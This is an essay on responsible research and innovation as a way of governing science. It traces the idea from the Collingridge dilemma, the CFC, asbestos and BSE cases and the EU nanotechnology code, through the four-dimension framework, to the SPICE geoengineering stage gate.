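# Responsible research and innovation: steering emerging technologies toward public benefit

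## What problem is responsible innovation meant to solve?

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing science and technology while people can still change what they are making. Its advocates want researchers, funders and companies to anticipate consequences, question their own aims, involve people from outside the laboratory and change course in response. The approach took shape in the 2000s, mainly in Europe, among social scientists, philosophers and research funding officials. From 2011 the European Union promoted its own version, called responsible research and innovation, or RRI. The approach is usually applied to emerging technologies, whose uses, effects and rules are not yet settled. Nanotechnology was the early test case, followed by synthetic biology, AI and quantum computing.

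Courts already award damages, regulators license products, and ethics committees review experiments on people. Advocates of responsible innovation argue that these safeguards are not enough, because harm tends to be discovered late, and by then there is often nobody who can fairly be held responsible for it.

### The control dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge set out the standard version of the problem of lateness in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet, he wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes this passage but disputes that it describes a true dilemma. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers could have altered its design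 without much trouble, but no one could have predicted its effect on city air.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because young technologies keep changing form, and their effects show only once people have built them into products, sold them widely and arranged their lives around them. So the mass use that supplies the evidence also makes it harder to act on.

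Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example. Chemical companies introduced them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and on the evidence available at the time, they made kitchens safer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed to a voluntary limit on production a year later. In May 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by nearly half. By then builders and manufacturers were using CFCs in air conditioning, refrigeration and insulation, according to *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*, an obituary of one of the discoverers in the trade publication Modern Building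 Services. Another discoverer, Shanklin (2010), acknowledges in *Reflections on the ozone hole* that the Antarctic station did not originally set out to track long-term changes in ozone. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs in September 1987. More than half a century earlier, when CFCs were new, a few firms could have chosen an alternative.

The CFC case also shows the limits of Collingridge's scheme. Late control was expensive, but governments managed it. They had also acted earlier, on partial knowledge. During the eleven years when they had a serious warning but no measurement to confirm it, they restricted CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators.

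Asbestos fits the scheme even less well. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898. The UK government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, a delay that ignorance cannot explain. The agency concludes that sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm, but that in many cases people ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones. Better foresight may help with unforeseen harms, but it does little when powerful people would rather not hear a warning, a problem that any approach built on thinking ahead has to address.

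### Who answers for the harm

Liability law deals with harm after it has happened. A claimant usually has to show that a particular defendant caused particular damage and, in negligence claims, that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. These tests are hard to apply to the damage to the ozone layer. Chemical firms made a legal product, refrigerator makers bought it, householders scrapped their old machines, and officials permitted all of it. Each contributed a little, and for forty years no one had reason to expect the result. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck called this "organised irresponsibility", a condition in which institutions divide the work so finely that the harm comes from the whole arrangement and no single part has to answer for it.

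Risk regulation lets officials step in before anyone gets hurt, but they need an identified hazard and some estimate of its likelihood. If nobody knows which effect to test for, a product can pass every test and still cause harm. Regulators also tend to see a product near the end of its development, after investors have spent their money, and they ask whether it is safe. Their remit generally doesn't cover whether anyone needs it or who will gain from it.

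René von Schomberg, a philosopher who became an official at the European Commission, based his case for a new approach on this gap. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) reports that he contrasted the nineteenth-century inventor, who could create a monster alone, with today's networks of university researchers, companies and pressure groups, in which accountability becomes diffuse. He also thought it "unethical and even unreasonable" to hold one individual responsible for the side effects of collective action (quoted in Ruggiu, 2014, *Responsibilisation phenomena*). The Nanotechnology Project's *Organising Collective Responsibility* summarises the remedy as deliberately sharing responsibility through codes of conduct and organised deliberation, alongside ordinary regulation.

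### What people had already tried

The oldest attempt at early warning was technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it. The US Congress created an office for this purpose in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. According to Zwart and colleagues, technology assessment dominated science governance until the 1990s, and critics complained that scientists and engineers did most of the work, presented it as neutral, and treated technologies as tools for solving problems that someone else had defined. It also faced Collingridge's problem, since early assessments were largely guesswork. Dutch scholars around Arie Rip tried to fix this with constructive technology assessment. Social scientists gave up the role of expert and organised meetings between groups that otherwise worked apart, so that future users could give their views while a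 design could still be changed. Responsible innovation later borrowed much from their work.

The response in genetics was different and much better funded. In 1988, at the press conference announcing his appointment to lead the Human Genome Project, James Watson said without warning that the US National Institutes of Health should pay for research on the project's ethical and social implications. The resulting programme, ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications), formally began in 1990. It received between 3 and 5 per cent of the genome institute's research budget, which made the National Institutes of Health the world's largest public funder of bioethics. The European Commission followed in 1994 with ELSA, where the A stood for "aspects". The Dutch national genomics initiative spent 5 per cent of its budget on such research and in 2004 opened a centre that ran about fifty projects.

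Michael Yesley, whose critique Zwart and colleagues recount, thought the money bought very little. In his view, the programme existed to advance genetics rather than to judge it, its scholars wrote mostly for other scholars, and an advisory committee would have had more effect on policy. Zwart and colleagues, who write as participants in the field, reply that the American programme produced some fiercely critical work, such as Lily Kay's study of how molecular genetics became entangled with the post-war American military. This answers the charge that the scholarship was tame, but is a weaker answer to the charge that it had no influence, because a critical book can be published without changing plans for sequencing.

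They also concede that the scientists under study had a say in which problems the ethicists took up, and that the ethicists concentrated on privacy, patient autonomy and health risk at the expense of matters such as global justice. *Reflection as a Deliberative and Distributed Practice* reports that some commentators found the European studies too critical of science, while others found them too friendly to it. The ethicists worked alongside the research but had no formal role in directing it.

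### Beef, crops and very small particles

Two food scares turned this from an academic complaint into a political one. In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Ministers and officials reassured the public about beef until March 1996, when scientists confirmed a human form. Cleeland (2018), in *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, puts the toll at 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million more killed as a precaution and, at the time of the count, 164 human deaths in Britain. Many of the policy makers involved maintained that they had been extremely cautious, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, argue that the government did not properly take into account the scientific evidence it had. BSE was thus more like asbestos than like CFCs. It damaged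 the standing of official experts who vouched for safety, as well as the beef trade.

Regulators examined genetically modified (GM) crops for risks to health and the environment before they reached European shops. Many objectors had other concerns, such as who would control the seed and what sort of farming the crops would encourage, which the approval process did not address. The EU stopped approving new GM products in 1998 and did not start again until 2004.

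Policy makers drew two lessons, and the difference between them has persisted in responsible innovation. The democratic lesson was that citizens should have a say in research because they pay for much of it and live with the results. The commercial lesson was that a public that feels ignored may refuse to buy the resulting products. Zwart and colleagues acknowledge that the European ethics programmes served both purposes and were partly meant to prevent another GM "debacle".

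Both lessons were reasons to consult the public earlier. In 2004 James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis, writing for the London think tank Demos, argued that public engagement should move "upstream", to the point where scientists and funders are still choosing what to work on. Earlier efforts had mostly assumed that people objected to a technology because they did not understand it, and that more explanation would end their objections. Upstream engagement started from the possibility that people understood the technology well enough and wanted something else.

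Nanotechnology emerged in time to be a test case for responsible innovation. It involves working on matter at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where familiar materials can behave in unfamiliar ways. It promised a great deal and attracted heavy public funding, but nobody knew much about the hazards. The European Commission alone had put 1.4 billion euros into 550 projects, according to Harvard Law School's *European Commission Adopts Nanosciences Code of Conduct* (2008). Nanotechnology's promoters badly wanted to avoid a repeat of the controversy over GM. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, describe a felt need to "get it right the first time".

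"Responsible development" became the phrase for this in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, Congress passed a nanotechnology research act in 2003 that provided for public discussion, including citizens' panels. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field, made responsible development one of its goals. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering used similar language in an influential 2004 report, and the European Commission adopted it a year later. Researchers on the DEEPEN project (2009), an EU-funded study of nanotechnology's ethics, noted that experiments in governance had accompanied the field since it began in the late 1990s.

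Shelley-Egan, who worked on the project, and De Jong repeat its main criticism of the experiments, that responsible development had become a conversation in which anyone could take part and be heard politely. The conversation didn't lead to a decision that would leave some participants worse off and others better off, so nobody had to win an argument, and real conflicts of interest stayed hidden. Holding the discussion earlier in a technology's development had solved the problem of timing but had not settled what the discussion was for.

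The Dutch tied the idea more closely to industry. Between 2005 and 2007 the national research council, NWO, and six ministries prepared a programme called *Maatschappelijk Verantwoord Innoveren* (roughly "socially responsible innovation"), known in English as "responsible innovation". It funded research in partnership with companies, which earlier ethics programmes had largely left out. Zwart and colleagues distrusted this arrangement. They said the calls for proposals favoured the leading sectors of the Dutch economy and fixed in advance both the eligible topics and the issues applicants had to address, on the principle that responsible innovation is simply better innovation. They had a stake, since the Dutch genomics centre that Zwart directed was about to lose its funding as the new programme started, but their worry is reasonable. Researchers who work closely with a company may be able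 to influence its decisions, but they may also find it awkward to say that a product should not exist.

### The nanotechnology code

In February 2008 the European Commission tried to write the new responsibilities down. Its motives were mixed from the start. Its consultation paper, *Towards a Code of Conduct for Responsible Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies Research*, described public acceptance as a precondition for selling nanotechnology products. The paper proposed three principles: precaution, inclusiveness and integrity. After the consultation there were seven: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability.

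The final text, the European Commission's *Code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008), is voluntary, but parts of it are quite specific. Under the code, funders should require a risk assessment with every proposal. They should not pay for research that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, and the Commission gave artificial viruses that can cause disease as an example. Until long-term safety studies exist, researchers should avoid work that puts nano-objects into food, toys or the human body. The broad directions of research should be open to everyone with a stake in them.

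Most of the trouble came from a sentence in the accountability principle, which said that researchers and their organisations should remain "accountable for the social, environmental and human health impacts" that their work may have on present and future generations. Many scientists believe in a division of moral labour, in which they make discoveries and the people who turn those discoveries into products are responsible for the products. A chemist who first makes a particle rarely controls what a cosmetics firm does with it twenty years later. Critics can fairly reply that scientists readily take credit for the distant benefits of research, especially when applying for grants. But foreseeing a benefit in general terms is very different from answering for every harm, and the Commission did not explain what "accountable" meant, to whom researchers would be accountable, or what the penalty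 would be. Some respondents had asked it to clarify liability as early as 2007.

The clause also fit poorly with the problem that prompted it. If harm arises because many parties each contribute a part, a code that covers only research puts the burden on one of them. In the Commission's second consultation, in 2009 and 2010, three quarters of respondents, and 89 per cent of researchers, wanted the code to reach beyond research. Ruggiu suspects that a sense that the code's scope was unfair helped keep people from complying.

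Only about 19 of the 49 respondents in that consultation said they were applying the code. In a separate survey by NanoCode, an EU-funded project that studied how to put the code into practice, 21 per cent of participants had adopted it. People who answer surveys about a code of conduct probably care about it more than most, so the true rate may well have been lower. By 2011 the Netherlands was the only country that had taken steps to implement the code. Ruggiu blames much of this on vague drafting and bureaucratic language, but also on the lack of consequences for not complying. Ruggiu suggests making compliance a condition of public funding or adding stage gates, which are decision points that a project may pass only after meeting stated conditions.

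In its 2012 final report, the NanoCode project, which had studied the code, nevertheless recommended extending the code's principles to all new technologies and to science as a whole (Nanowerk, *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research*, 2013). By then the Commission was working on a broader recommendation in the same spirit, under the heading of responsible research and innovation.

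## What does the framework ask people to do?

The European Commission took up the phrase "responsible research and innovation" before its officials had settled what it meant. In May 2011 Octavi Quintana, one of its research directors, opened a workshop in Brussels by asking the experts there to help define it. A week later, at a meeting in the French Embassy in London, René von Schomberg circulated a paper with a working definition. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, recount both meetings and concede that the idea might "intuitively feel right" but lacked clarity about definition, practice and motive. In 2013 they published their own definition. Much of the later literature starts from either that text or von Schomberg's paper.

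### Two definitions

In von Schomberg's version, RRI is "a transparent, interactive process" through which innovators and "societal actors" (campaigners, users, regulators and others with a stake) become "mutually responsive to each other". Together they try to make the innovation process and its "marketable products" ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), von Schomberg links each of these goals to European law. An acceptable product respects the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to privacy, and meets EU safety standards. A sustainable one serves the EU's economic, social and environmental objectives together. A socially desirable one advances aims that the member states wrote into their treaty, such as quality of life and equality between women and men. Von Schomberg wanted positive goals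 because product regulation doesn't assess whether a technology does any good and leaves that to the market.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, define responsible innovation without such goals, as caring for the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". They chose the language of care to contrast with accountability and liability, which concern past actions. Their wording also covers research that isn't aimed at a product. They developed the framework partly alongside a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which the phrase "marketable products" doesn't describe well.

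The difference matters when somebody has to judge a project. A critic can use von Schomberg's goals to judge that a finished product fails, for instance because it exposes private data. But the goals can clash. Owen and colleagues pointed out that they include both economic growth and environmental quality, and asked which should get more emphasis. The 2013 definition avoids this conflict by describing how people should behave while the outcome is still unknown. However, this means a team could do everything Stilgoe and colleagues recommend and still make something harmful.

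### Questions from the public

To help scientists act on a duty of care for the future, Stilgoe and colleagues offered a list of questions drawn from members of the public. British public bodies had funded dialogues in which citizens discussed new fields, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, with scientists and each other. Phil Macnaghten and Jason Chilvers compared 17 of these dialogues and looked for concerns that recurred across technologies. The 2013 paper sorts the resulting questions by whether they concern the products, process or purpose of research.

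Product questions are about results: how the risks and benefits will fall on different people, what other effects there might be, and what nobody might ever find out. Process questions are about how the work is run: who controls it, who takes part, how people define and measure the risks, and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Purpose questions are about whether to do the work at all: why researchers are doing it, who will gain, and what the alternatives are.

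Existing safeguards cover this list unevenly. Regulators ask product questions, mainly about risk. Ethics committees ask some of the process questions, but Owen and colleagues note that these committees cover only the conduct of research on people, animals and genetic material. Hardly anyone has the job of asking about purpose, though Owen and colleagues put it first. They wanted people to deliberate before a project begins about what science should do, as well as what it should avoid. At the Alzheimer's Society, a British charity they cite as an example, some 200 carers and people with dementia help to set research priorities and sit on the panels that award grants. Owen and colleagues admit that such participation conflicts with scientific freedom, and that the conflict is sharper in basic science than in product development, where firms have long consulted their users.

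The list is limited to what people in one country asked when organisers invited them to talk about topics the organisers had chosen. Still, it is better evidence of what the public wants to know than a list philosophers drew up on their own.

Someone also has to find the time, people and authority to deal with the answers. Stilgoe and colleagues group the work under four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

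### Anticipation

Anticipation means working through several plausible futures and asking what each would call for now, whereas prediction tries to say what will happen. The typical question starts with "what if". Von Schomberg's example shows why prediction is the wrong aim. Microsoft sold Kinect, a motion sensor, for computer games, and surgeons later used it in keyhole operations, which the company had not foreseen. A team practising anticipation would probably not have guessed this either, but it could have expected users to find other purposes for a cheap sensor that tracks bodies, and some of those purposes might have been unwelcome.

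The techniques include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), scenario writing, technology assessment and vision assessment. In vision assessment, analysts examine the promises that researchers and companies make about a technology, because those promises attract money and shape plans long before they come true.

Some scientists may resist anticipation, which Stilgoe and colleagues expected them to see as a threat to their autonomy or to the line of work they had already committed to. Good scenarios also take time and money. Timing is difficult too, because of Collingridge's control dilemma. *Synthesizing an implementation framework for responsible research and innovation* (Fraaije and Flipse, 2019) reviewed 29 academic and policy documents and found no general rule for when to do the exercise. It has to come early enough to be constructive and late enough to be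 meaningful. The usual advice is to repeat it, which is sensible and helps manage the control dilemma but doesn't solve it.

### Reflexivity

Reflexivity means that researchers examine the aim of their work, the assumptions behind it and the limits of what they know. Good scientists already check their controls, look for errors and submit to peer review, but in doing so they generally take the aim for granted. For example, engineers designing sensors to monitor frail people at home would normally ask whether the device detects falls reliably. To be reflexive, they would also ask who decided that monitoring was the answer, and whether the people being monitored wanted it or only their relatives did. Stilgoe and colleagues add that this should happen in the open, where outsiders can join in.

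Fraaije and Flipse found that writers on the subject want researchers to recognise and challenge three influences on their decisions: their personal values, the norms of their discipline and the constraints of their institution. To encourage this, universities and funders can place social scientists or philosophers in laboratories, train scientists and engineers alongside people from other disciplines, or adopt codes of conduct. A moratorium, an agreed pause in research, can also give people time to think.

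The main obstacle to reflexivity is the moral division of labour that hampered the nanotechnology code. A scientist who believes that ethics is someone else's job has little reason to practise it, and careers in science rarely depend on it. The case for reflexivity also has a gap, because none of the documents that Fraaije and Flipse reviewed presents it as improving a product directly, and it helps only if it leads somebody to decide differently.

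### Inclusion

Inclusion gives outsiders a say in which questions are discussed and which options count as realistic, whereas an ordinary consultation collects reactions to a proposal the organisation has already drawn up. The methods range from focus groups and citizens' juries, in which a small panel hears evidence and reaches a view, to putting lay members on expert committees. To judge such exercises, Stilgoe and colleagues borrowed criteria from the French sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors: how early people join in, how diverse they are, and how serious and sustained the discussion is.

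Fraaije and Flipse found more emphasis on inclusion than on any other dimension, and several different reasons for it. Some authors want to learn from people with practical experience. Some want to share responsibility for problems, such as climate change, that no single organisation can solve. Others hold that citizens have a right to take part, whether or not the product improves. Some want public support, and one report in the review recommends treating citizens as co-creators to get "the buy-in" of customers from the start.

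This last motive is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. Innovators who invite people in only to win them over have no use for criticism, because they never planned to change the product. For this reason Owen and colleagues insist that the motive should be to make better decisions or to respect people's right to a say. Yet Quintana told the Brussels workshop that the Commission needed to involve civil society "very upstream to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards", which sounds more like the commercial lesson of the GM crops affair than the democratic one. Outsiders can more easily check whether anything was still open to change when people were invited than why they were invited.

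Unequal power is a further obstacle, since a patient on a panel of professors may not feel free to disagree. Critics can also always ask what entitles a few dozen participants to speak for a country. Some researchers cited in the review recommend training participants and helping them develop their arguments. This may make the discussion more equal, but it also gives the organisers influence over what participants say.

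### Responsiveness

Responsiveness is the capacity to change the shape or direction of research when circumstances, knowledge or public values call for it. The other dimensions depend on it to make a difference. Without it, a scenario exercise produces only a report, and a citizens' jury whose verdict nobody has to consider may leave its members more cynical than before. Fraaije and Flipse map how the dimensions support one another, with anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion all feeding into responsiveness. They also stress that the response must have substance, meaning it could affect the course of the work.

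Responsiveness also requires more of institutions than the other dimensions do. A researcher can reflect alone and sketch scenarios with a few colleagues, but can seldom redirect a research programme. The techniques that Stilgoe and colleagues list are therefore largely tools for funders, regulators and managers. They include stage gates, moratoriums, technical standards, different rules on patents, and funding programmes built around social problems. Many of the obstacles are institutional as well. A funder that has published a ten-year technology roadmap, or a university that has licensed a patent, has reasons to continue regardless of the outcome of a public dialogue.

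Stilgoe and colleagues wrote that the dimensions "do not float freely but must connect as an integrated whole", and also that they can conflict with each other. Inviting people in at the very beginning gives them the most influence, but there may be too little to discuss then for anyone to anticipate much. Discussing alarming scenarios in public may make scientists defensive, and so less willing to question their own assumptions. Every link on Fraaije and Flipse's map is positive, but they drew it from documents that recommend RRI, which are less likely than other sources to describe one part hindering another.

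### Value-sensitive design

One technique for responsiveness is an older approach called value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues in the United States developed from the 1990s, mainly for computer systems. Designers first identify the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it. They then study what these people care about and use the findings to make technical choices. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who brought the method into responsible innovation, suggests treating values as requirements on a par with storage capacity or bandwidth.

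Von Schomberg describes a case where considering privacy earlier might have helped. The Netherlands spent 300 million euros over 15 years on a national system of electronic patient records, then abandoned it in 2011 after the senate voted it down over privacy. The developers had left questions such as who owned the data until very late, when they were difficult to deal with. If they had made privacy a requirement from the start, they would have had to decide early where to store records and who could open them.

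The method is more concrete than the four dimensions, but narrower. It helps people design a system well, but they have usually already decided to build one, so it is weak on questions of purpose. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* combines it with RRI, which the paper describes as having no particular ethical theory of its own. Both approaches assume that designers can find out what people value. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of the first decade of the Journal of Responsible Innovation, includes Boenink and Kudina's objection that values are not stable things ready to be collected. People often discover what they value by interpreting a new situation, and a technology may change what they value. If so, designers need to ask again once people are using the system.

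### The British version: anticipate, reflect, engage, act

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of those fields in Britain, adopted the framework most directly. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe helped it turn the four dimensions into four verbs (anticipate, reflect, engage and act), or AREA. As EPSRC explains it, researchers anticipate by describing and analysing possible impacts without trying to predict. They reflect by considering the purposes and motives of the research and what remains uncertain. They engage by opening these matters to wider debate, and act by using the results to influence the direction of the work. ORBIT's *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers* sets out a version used in computing, which applies each verb to process, product, purpose and people.

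EPSRC recommends that all its researchers show awareness of the principles and commitment to them, but it "does not wish to be prescriptive" about how. It accepts that detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted in some projects, while others may require a responsible innovation approach. Researchers are expected to examine their own motives and to "anticipate, reflect and engage" on the wider effects of their work. This list omits the framework's fourth verb, "act". Instead, researchers should inform EPSRC and their own institution of any concerns, dilemmas or opportunities that emerge. This is a reasonable division of work if EPSRC acts on the information, since a funder has more power to redirect research than a single laboratory. If it doesn't, the framework loses the element on which the other three depend.

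Doctoral students have less choice about taking part. Instruction in responsible innovation is mandatory at the EPSRC's centres for doctoral training, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation*.

Applicants now encounter RRI mostly as a question on a form. EPSRC is one of seven research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. UKRI announced that from May 2026 research and fellowship applicants would have to answer a structured set of policy questions, including some on ethics and RRI. The main question, given in UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, is what ethical or RRI implications the proposed work has. Applicants who think there are none must explain why. Assessors check that applicants have identified the relevant issues and the wider implications, and that they have plans to increase the benefits,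 reduce unintended harm and manage all this throughout the project. Further questions cover misuse, animals, human participants and genetically modified organisms.

A careful applicant could use this section to do everything in the 2013 framework, and individual councils can add their own guidance. But the standard criteria focus heavily on anticipation. They do not mention involving anyone outside the project, and they have applicants explain how they will maximise the benefits but not who decided that these were benefits. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* departs further from the original idea by including, among the aims of responsible innovation, reducing barriers to the adoption and spread of new technology. Stilgoe and colleagues would first ask whether people had good reasons for putting up those barriers.

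### Other lists

Several authors have searched the literature to check whether four dimensions is the right number. Burget, Bardone and Pedaste reviewed 235 articles in 2017 and found the same four, plus two emerging ones, sustainability and care. Fraaije and Flipse added transparency, arguing that people cannot join a discussion of a technology they have not heard about, or challenge decisions whose basis they cannot see. They acknowledged that patents and trade secrets sometimes prevent full openness, in which case innovators should at least be open about what they are withholding. Other authors propose honesty or accountability. The European Commission's list, the RRI keys, consists instead of policy topics such as gender and open access.

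The agreement between reviews shows that the framework has been influential, but not that researchers working independently would have arrived at the same four dimensions. Fraaije and Flipse used those dimensions as their starting categories, and many of the articles in this literature cite the 2013 paper.

### Is it too vague?

The most common complaint about responsible innovation is that nobody can say what it is. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, whom Fraaije and Flipse quote, compared a wide range of definitions and concluded that it is "by no means clear what exactly the term refers to", or how to practise it once that is known. Owen and colleagues saw the difficulty in 2012, when they remarked that few people would argue for irresponsible research. The meaning has not narrowed much since. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, which covers about 300 articles, describes the concept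 as "underdetermined" and "contested", and lists a sample of more than sixty related frameworks and ideas, from citizen science to "slow innovation". Its authors, who edit the journal, regard the variety as healthy.

Defenders reply that critics are wrong to look for rules in the framework, because it is a set of questions. What counts as responsible will differ between a vaccine and a quantum computer, and a fixed list would encourage researchers to tick boxes. EPSRC takes this view in *Research integrity in healthcare technologies*, where it says there is "no prescriptive overarching checklist". Res-AGorA, a European research project on the governance of RRI, took this view furthest. Its members declined to specify what responsibility should consist of and designed a process for the people involved to negotiate it themselves.

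The reply works fairly well for procedure, because questions can be specific enough for an observer to tell whether people have asked them. *Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation*, a study of student teams in a synthetic biology competition, turned the four dimensions into indicators. For anticipation, the researchers looked for signs that students could ask "what if" questions and recognise complexity. For inclusion, they looked for engagement beyond the most obvious stakeholders.

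The framework is less useful for judging what counts as a good answer, because its questions come with no standard for passing. Wickson and Carew tried to grade performance in a framework that Fraaije and Flipse discuss, rating one-off reflection as good, occasional reflection as great and periodic reflection as exemplary. But these ratings measure how often people reflect, and a team could reflect every month without ever doubting its plans. Von Schomberg's definition also requires somebody to decide what is socially desirable, and the questions don't settle that.

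A better test would be whether the answers changed anything, although a team that changes nothing may have had a sound plan to begin with. It would help if researchers wrote down beforehand what new information would lead them to stop or change course, and who would have the authority to make them. The framework leaves both points open, but a funder can settle them by attaching conditions to a grant.

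## Can a funder use it to decide whether an experiment goes ahead?

In 2011 British research councils attached conditions of this kind to a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its scientists wanted to know whether people could cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts about 15 km up. This is one form of solar geoengineering, which means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space. Volcanoes do something similar. *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (Owen, 2014) reports that global temperatures fell by half a degree Celsius for several months after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

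Three councils, including EPSRC, funded the project from 2010. Scientists did most of the work at desks and in laboratories, where they compared candidate particles, modelled their effects on rainfall and ozone, and studied past eruptions. Engineers also studied how to get the particles into the air. One idea was a 20 km pipe held up by a giant helium balloon, and they proposed testing a version about 1 km long outdoors. They would pump fresh water through it, which would have had no effect on the climate, and watch how the pipe and balloon moved in the wind.

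*Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) accurately describes this test both as a balloon spraying water over the English countryside and as Britain's first field trial of climate engineering technology. A safety inspector would have considered only the balloon, but most of the objections were about the climate engineering.

### The stage gate

The councils withheld the money for the outdoor test until the team had passed a stage gate. An independent panel would judge the team's answers to a set of criteria, then recommend whether the test should proceed and on what conditions (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013). The councils kept the final decision. The panel included an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. Macnaghten, who chaired it, was also trying out the framework he was developing with Owen and Stilgoe.

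The panel met in June 2011 and considered five criteria.

| What the team had to show | Dimension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the main risks are known, managed and acceptable | None given | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | None given | Passed |
| The team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Reflexivity | Passed, pending more work |
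| The team has described possible future uses and their impacts, and can review them as new information emerges | Anticipation, responsiveness | Passed, pending more work |
| The team has ways of finding out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Inclusion | Passed, pending more work |

The dimensions are those on Macnaghten's slides. The 2013 paper on the framework matches them to the criteria a little differently. In both versions, the team met the two criteria that any regulator would recognise, so an ordinary safety review would have allowed the balloon flight. The team fell short on the other three, which went beyond those two.

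The panel then told the team that it still had to write a communication plan for people living near the site, consult groups with a stake in the project, such as environmental organisations, and keep a "living document" on the risks, ethics and social aspects of solar geoengineering, updated as the project went on. Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, who ran the public consultation for the gate, report these requirements in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013). In September 2011 the councils postponed the test, which the team had hoped to carry out that autumn, to give the team time to meet the requirements.

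### What 32 people thought

The councils had commissioned the public consultation as evidence for the fifth criterion, so it had a decision to inform, which public consultations on science often lack. Recruiters approached people in public places in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham and invited them to discuss "societal responses to climate change", without mentioning geoengineering. Thirty-two people took part, in three workshops of a day and a half each.

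On the first day, participants discussed climate change and learned about four techniques, including stratospheric particles. The organisers described the idea of a 20 km pipe but did not mention SPICE. For homework, participants explained to a friend or relative what they had learned. On the second day, they heard about the test and the stage gate, then put their own questions to an engineer from the project.

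Almost all of the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, provided that it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with the technology it was meant to serve. Participants saw the technology as a stopgap that would leave the cause of climate change untouched, and they doubted that governments could ever agree on how to run it. Several also questioned the order of the research, and one thought it could be a waste of money to test a delivery system before anyone knew whether the technique worked. Others asked how much engineers could learn about a 20 km pipe from a 1 km one.

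Pidgeon and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance" and warn against reading it as support for geoengineering. Their study design probably made acceptance more likely, because it presented the test separately, as strictly limited research. Macnaghten and a colleague ran seven discussion groups that concentrated on the technology and its politics, and heard much more hostility. Participants doubted that research could be kept apart from use, since nobody would know the full effects until the technology was tried on the whole planet. So a funder may get different answers depending on whether it asks about the experiment or about what the experiment is for.

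The panel took the public's questions more seriously than the public's limited endorsement. For instance, it demanded a living document to address participants' worry about what would happen after the test.

The workshops left out everyone who already had a strong view, because the organisers recruited people with no prior knowledge of the subject. The SPICE team was supposed to consult them after the panel's review. Before it had done so, an international coalition of campaigners wrote an open letter to the minister responsible for climate policy. They argued that the test would distract from cutting emissions and signal that Britain was not negotiating in good faith, objections that proof of the balloon's safety could not have answered.

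### Why the balloon never flew

In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, announced that the team had called off the test. (Pidgeon and colleagues date the cancellation to June.) He cited the continuing lack of agreed rules for geoengineering research and a patent application. Before the project won its funding, one of its engineers had applied to patent a way of delivering particles by balloon and pipe, together with an outside consultant who had advised at the workshop where the project took shape. Many of their colleagues learned of the application only about a year into the project. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

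Pidgeon and colleagues call the patent the primary cause of the cancellation. The gate did not formally stop the test, since the panel never recommended a refusal and the team withdrew before the councils had to make a final decision. But the gate did delay the test, and without the delay the balloon would probably have flown in the autumn of 2011, before the patent became a public problem. The criteria also made the patent harder to dismiss, because the team had to describe the project's purpose clearly, and a patent on the delivery system suggested that somebody expected the system to be used.

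The panel could have considered ownership sooner. None of its five criteria covered it, even though Pidgeon and colleagues list "Who owns it?" among the usual questions for early public engagement. The workshop participants hardly discussed patents either, but some said, unprompted, that they distrusted commercial involvement in geoengineering.

It is harder to say how much the campaigners contributed. The panel had asked for more consultation in June, before the campaigners' letter, so the councils already had grounds for a delay. But the controversy made restarting the test riskier for the councils and gave the team a good idea of how further consultation would go.

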